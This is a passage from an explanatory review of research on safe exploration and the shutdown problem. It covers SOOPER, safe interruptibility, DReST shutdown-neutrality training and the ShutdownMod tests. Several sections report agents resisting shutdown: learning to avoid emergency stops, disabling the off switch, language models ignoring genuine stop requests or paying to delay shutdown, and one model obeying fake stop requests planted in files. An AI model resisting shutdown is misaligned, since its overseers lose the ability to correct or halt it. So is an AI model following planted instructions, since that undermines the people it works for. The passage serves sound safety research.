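Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, offer a more practical version called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. At each step on the real machine, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy takes over after the next action. As long as the sum is below the safety budget, the new policy may act. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an estimate of 5 lets the new policy continue, while an estimate of 7 makes the cautious policy take over. (This example ignores discounting.)

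SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned model of the machine. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of what that policy would still earn. This resembles a stop payoff equal to the value of a fallback, but a fixed rule rather than an adversary ends the run, so the learner gains by finding safe ways to continue. Wendl and colleagues prove that the machine stays within its budget throughout learning with high probability, and that the policy approaches the best safe one. The proof requires a safe starting policy and known limits on how abruptly the machine's behaviour can change. In standard simulations, SOOPER did better than earlier methods on safety and reward.

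### When an emergency stop counts as an ending

Pronovost and colleagues found that a learner can become far too cautious without any worst-case assumption. In one of their experiments with the simulated lunar lander, they started from an existing policy and continued training with the added reward set to zero on every step, including the steps on which the supervisor pressed the emergency stop. Nothing in the rewards gave the policy a reason to change. But the training program treated each emergency stop as a termination. The policy learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. (Pronovost and colleagues show the result as training curves without stating final figures.)

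The loss of all later reward outweighs everything else in the objective, including the term that pulls the policy towards the original one. For example, if the next state is worth 50 and γ is 0.99, termination lowers the target from 49.5 to 0. An explicit penalty of 1 for being stopped would hardly matter in comparison.

Their remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation. With e = 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise, the target changes from −e to

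−e + γV(s')

This suits their purpose because the supervisor stops the agent only to teach it, and they tested the finished policies without a supervisor. It would be wrong for a machine that people will keep stopping after it is deployed.

Truncation alone doesn't make avoiding stops a good goal. In the main lunar-lander tests, the supervisor intervened when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, and a landing counted as a success if it scored at least 200. The method that learned only to avoid stops succeeded in 62% of landings, compared with 99% for RIFT, which also stays close to the starting policy. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the first method's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. When random false alarms interrupted 99% of otherwise successful runs, though, RIFT succeeded in 61% of tests, about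 the same as the other method's 59%.

These learners faced ordinary stops from a supervisor who reacted to what they did, so better behaviour could prevent a stop, whereas Mguni's stopper also interrupts good runs. None of them was a minimax learner. The experiment shows how much valuing an interrupted episode at zero can harm performance, but not what a controller would learn against a worst-case stopper.

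### An agent that avoided its opponent and missed its goal

*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) is sometimes relevant to this debate because it combined Q-learning with an adversary. The agent started in one corner of a six-by-six grid, and its goal was in the opposite corner. It received −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. A collision with a moving adversary gave it −100 and ended the episode. The adversary also used Q-learning and earned a reward for each collision. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and the researchers averaged their results over 50 runs of 2,000 episodes.

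Their modification was simple. If the action with the highest Q-value led into the adversary's cell, the agent took the second-best action instead. PRISM then calculated the chance of reaching the goal from a model of the trained agent:

| Agent | Collision rate | Total reward over 2,000 episodes | Chance of ever reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41% | −208,903 | 0 |
| Second-best action when blocked | 0% | −200,477 | 0 |
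| Extra reward based on distance to the goal | 5% | 45,240 | 1 |

The modified agent lost about 100 per episode, the penalty for wandering until time runs out. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues conclude that it put avoiding the adversary ahead of reaching its goal. But the agent without a defence had no chance of reaching the goal either, so caution replaced collisions with wandering rather than ruining a working policy. The third agent could reach the goal, but its chance of doing so within 100 steps was only 10%.

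The modified agent's rule looked one move ahead and did not involve a stopper. In the same grid without the moving adversary, a true worst-case controller with a stop payoff of zero would head for the goal. Standing still is penalized there, so going straight to the goal incurs a penalty of at most 9 before the stopper acts, while wandering incurs up to 100.

### When the cost is worth paying

The ten-step job also shows when refusing is sensible. Let q be the chance of a stop at the worst moment, just before the payment, and suppose there are no other stops. Starting the job is then worth 80.9(1 − q) − 9.6q, which is positive unless q is above 89%. The table shows how this threshold changes if the final reward is smaller or a stop at that moment does additional damage:

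| Final reward | Additional damage from the stop | Refusing is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 89% |
| 11 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 11 | 1,000 | 0.04% |

With a final reward of 11, the job yields only about 0.4 on average if nothing goes wrong, so refusing it loses little. Caution can also require little sacrifice in practice, as when the interplanetary flight became slightly safer for very little extra fuel.

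Irreversible damage has a similar effect on the threshold. If the stop wrecks the machine, the damage includes whatever the machine could have earned from other work. With damage this large, the designer would need to know q to within a fraction of a percentage point, and few machines have records good enough for that.

Finally, it matters whether someone can choose when the machine stops. If a random fault has a 1% chance of stopping it at each step, only about 0.9% of runs stop just before the payment. An attacker who can watch the machine can stop it at that point every time, so q becomes the probability that such an attacker exists. Past records are a poor guide to that probability, because an attacker may ignore the machine until it takes on jobs worth interrupting.

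## Whether such an agent would accept being shut down

A machine's operator, rather than an attacker, usually decides when it stops. Operators often have good reasons, so the machine has to stop when told to. Researchers call the problem of building a machine that does this the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version with three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. Training against a worst-case stopper helps with a related problem, the mess an agent leaves behind when it stops, but it may make the second requirement harder to meet.

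### An agent that is always ready

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents includes a principle of interruptibility, under which people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the means of stopping it. Pausing safely is difficult because some actions are irreversible and stopping halfway through a long plan can itself cause harm.

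Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server, and it can delete each original either before or after writing the copy. Both orders take the same number of steps, so an ordinary learner has no reason to prefer either. If the stop payoff is low whenever a record is on neither server, a learner trained against worst-case stopping writes the copy first. The operator can then stop the agent without checking what it is doing.

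An agent with less unfinished work may also be more willing to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded computing tasks and gave seven current language models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in replayed sessions with real developers. In 12% to 26% of these failures, depending on the setting, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. In another 5% to 14%, it was that the work was nearly finished.

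In all three settings, failures were rarest when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This fits the idea that models keep working because they value the unfinished work, although a stated reason may not be the real one. The experiment did not include an agent trained against a stopper.

### What the controller would pay to remove the stopper

A worst-case controller can gain by disabling the stopper. In the earlier example with four reward sequences, its best worst-case value is 1, while investing is worth 6 if nobody can stop it. If it could disable the stopper before the stopper reacted, it would give up as much as 5 in reward to do so, even if the operator pressed the button only once in ten years. A controller that plans for a random stop with a probability of 10% would give up at most 0.9, and one that plans for no stops would give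 up nothing.

The controller has an incentive to break its off switch only if it has an action that does so and its calculation accounts for the effect. The basic worst-case target takes its minimum in every state, whether or not the switch works there, so the controller gains nothing by breaking it. The incentive appears if the designer makes the model more accurate by removing the minimum wherever nobody can stop the machine, or if training uses a simulated stopper that the controller can disable.

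Whether the controller disables the stopper also depends on how long that takes. Suppose the controller must first spend one step, with a reward of 0, walking to the switch. A stopper who can always act would end the episode during that step, so the plan is worth 0 and the controller takes the steady option instead. The controller avoids sabotage that takes several steps for the same reason it avoids other plans that give up reward now for more later.

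Weakening the worst-case stopper makes the controller less cautious but can restore its incentive to resist shutdown. With an adversary weight of 0.4, walking to the switch and then investing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 6 = 3.24, compared with 2.4 for investing immediately. Even the full worst-case stopper may offer little protection with software agents, because a single command can sometimes shut down a monitoring program.

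The worst-case model also leads the controller to misinterpret a stop. Thorstad argues that many agents would accept a shutdown request because it is evidence that continuing would do harm. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning relies on this, because the agent is uncertain about what people want and learns from their attempts to stop it. A worst-case controller instead assumes that the stopper acts only when continuing is worth at least as much as stopping, so it would take a stop as evidence that things were going well.

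Thorstad also questions whether existing arguments show that it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. In Thorstad's view, these arguments need further assumptions, for example that the agent cares little about human wishes even after an emphatic warning. Training an agent to treat its overseer as an opponent could help make that assumption true.

### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

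One way to remove the incentive is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it has more reason to stay inside, though the person didn't intend this. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a worse outcome, in which an agent interrupted during training learns to go out of its way to disable the button.

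Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, such as forcing it to stand still. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best without them. Its target uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows, so interruptions lower its estimates. In one example, with γ = 0.5, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if the operator interrupts it at least half the time. A policy that avoids the interruptions is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns that policy instead. A small change to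 Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so it must sometimes ignore the button while learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent obeys with probability 1 − 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. This is 90% on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th, which is less reliable than an operator would want in an emergency.

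The training program also has to record interruptions correctly. If it counts them as terminations, the agent can still learn to avoid them, as the lunar lander described earlier did. When several agents are learning, one agent's results can depend on whether another was interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) handles this by deleting the experience recorded during interruptions.

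*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Q-learning result to any outside change to an agent's actions. It also shows that methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward do learn to avoid such changes. The drawback of ignoring them, as Q-learning does, is that the agent also won't learn to avoid damaging itself. A robot that ignores the risk of being interrupted by its operator would also ignore the risk of losing a motor, the risk Mguni wanted it to prepare for.

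### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

The second design restricts the agent's preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition they call POST. For example, the agent should prefer three coins to two when both runs last eight steps, but have no preference between a four-step run and an eight-step run, meaning that it chooses between the two lengths at random.

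Their reward function, DReST, encourages this by paying less for lengths the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays the same small grid many times without knowing which attempt it is on. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

N is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts, its reward on the third is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible in each run.

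In the main test, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Thornley and colleagues measured neutrality by how evenly the agent chose between the two lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Ten DReST agents averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ten ordinary agents, which almost always pressed the button, averaged 0.20 and 0.94.

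*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In grids the agents had not seen before, two kinds of DReST agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. They also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents.

In October 2026 Cullen and colleagues reran the language-model experiments because the order of the answer options had influenced some of their earlier results. They trained four models on written choices between shutdown times. On new choices of the same kind, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality and at least 0.99 for usefulness.

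A harder test asked whether the models would pay to delay shutdown. In one example, a model writing a legal summary had a 65% chance of an early shutdown. It could reduce this to 25% by writing a script, but the time spent on the script would lower the summary's score by 2 points whenever shutdown came. The average score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5, because a late shutdown allowed much better work. A neutral agent should decline. The table shows how often the models accepted, compared with models fine-tuned on an ordinary reward:

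| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST made every model less likely to give something up to delay shutdown, but in the main test all four still did so in about two thirds or more of their answers. The choices were also hypothetical, since no model was running a task that somebody could stop.

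Thorstad's main objection to DReST is that it trains agents to collect less reward than they could. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 100, a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. This loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Both agents still get the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent will rarely choose its running time directly, and will instead choose between actions that each leave the time of shutdown uncertain. They argue that a neutral agent can work effectively under those conditions. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this.

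### Combining readiness with neutrality

Orseau and Armstrong point out a gap in their method. If an operator plans to switch the agent off at 2 a.m., the agent should accept this and get its work into a suitable state beforehand. They write that this "may require a completely different solution". The agent has a reason to prepare only if it would lose something by being stopped, and that loss also gives it a reason to prevent the stop.

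A designer can separate the two by preventing the agent's actions from changing how often stops occur in its calculations. The basic worst-case target already does this if it keeps the minimum in every state, including those where the switch is broken. The target depends only on the reward, the next state, the stop payoff and the table, so the operator's actual interruptions don't change what the controller learns, provided that it keeps exploring and the program doesn't record the interruptions as terminations. This follows from the form of the target and is not a result from Orseau and Armstrong. The controller still prepares for the stops assumed in the target, which it can't prevent, but it has no incentive to cause or prevent real ones.

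However, the agent remains as cautious as before unless the designer gives it credit for unfinished work. The method is also less convincing for an agent that plans with its own model of the world. Thornley and colleagues warn that an agent trained to believe shutdown is impossible might discover the truth. An agent trained to believe that a broken switch still works could discover the truth too.

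POST also allows an agent to prefer being switched off at step five with its work in order over being switched off at step five with its work in pieces, because both runs have the same length. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If such an agent gives equal weight to a stop after the first reward and a stop after the second, investing is worth 1.5, the steady option 1.45 and delayed harm 1.4. Giving up 0.1 of reward to make the early stop much less likely would lower all three values by 0.1 and leave the weights unchanged, so the agent wouldn't do it. But its caution now depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.6 on the early stop, it would choose delayed harm. DReST also needs an algorithm that can learn to choose at random, which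 standard Q-learning can't, so it doesn't combine directly with the worst-case target.

A simpler option is to penalize the agent for every step on which a stop would do damage, whether or not one occurs. A maintenance robot that loses 1 point of reward for each step that a pump stays open has a reason to close it quickly. Disabling the switch would not remove the penalty, so ordinary Q-learning could remain neutral about stops. The designer has to set the penalty, and if it is too high the robot will refuse the job. None of these papers tests any of the three combinations.

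All three leave open what happens when disabling the switch has no downside for the agent, because the agent then has no reason to prefer either choice. Thornley and colleagues assume that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. A small penalty for touching the switch would make that true for the obvious ways of resisting, but not for ones the designer hasn't thought of.

An incentive to prevent stops is useful when the stops come from faults or attackers. A robot that has a worn motor replaced is doing what its owner wants. The agent can therefore keep the hostile model for those stops if it treats the operator's stops separately, which requires it to tell them apart. Biyani and colleagues tested what happens when it can't. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine stop requests on the command-line tasks when it had no way to verify them, and 11.7% when it did.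 Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4% of the genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones hidden in files and query results.
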